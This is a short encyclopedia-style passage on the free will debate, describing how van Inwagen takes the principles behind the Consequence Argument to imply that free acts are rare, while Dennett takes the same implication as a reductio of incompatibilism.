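Both sides can also agree about a step and draw opposite conclusions from it. Van Inwagen has argued that the principles behind the Consequence Argument imply that people rarely act freely. On his view, someone who sees every reason to do one thing and none to do another is unable to do the other, and someone who answers the telephone without thinking could not have let it ring. Several philosophers dispute that the principles imply this, but Daniel Dennett, who generally disagrees with van Inwagen about free will, considers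 the argument unanswerable. Van Inwagen concluded that free acts are rare, whereas Dennett concluded that the principles must be wrong and thanked him for a "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism".
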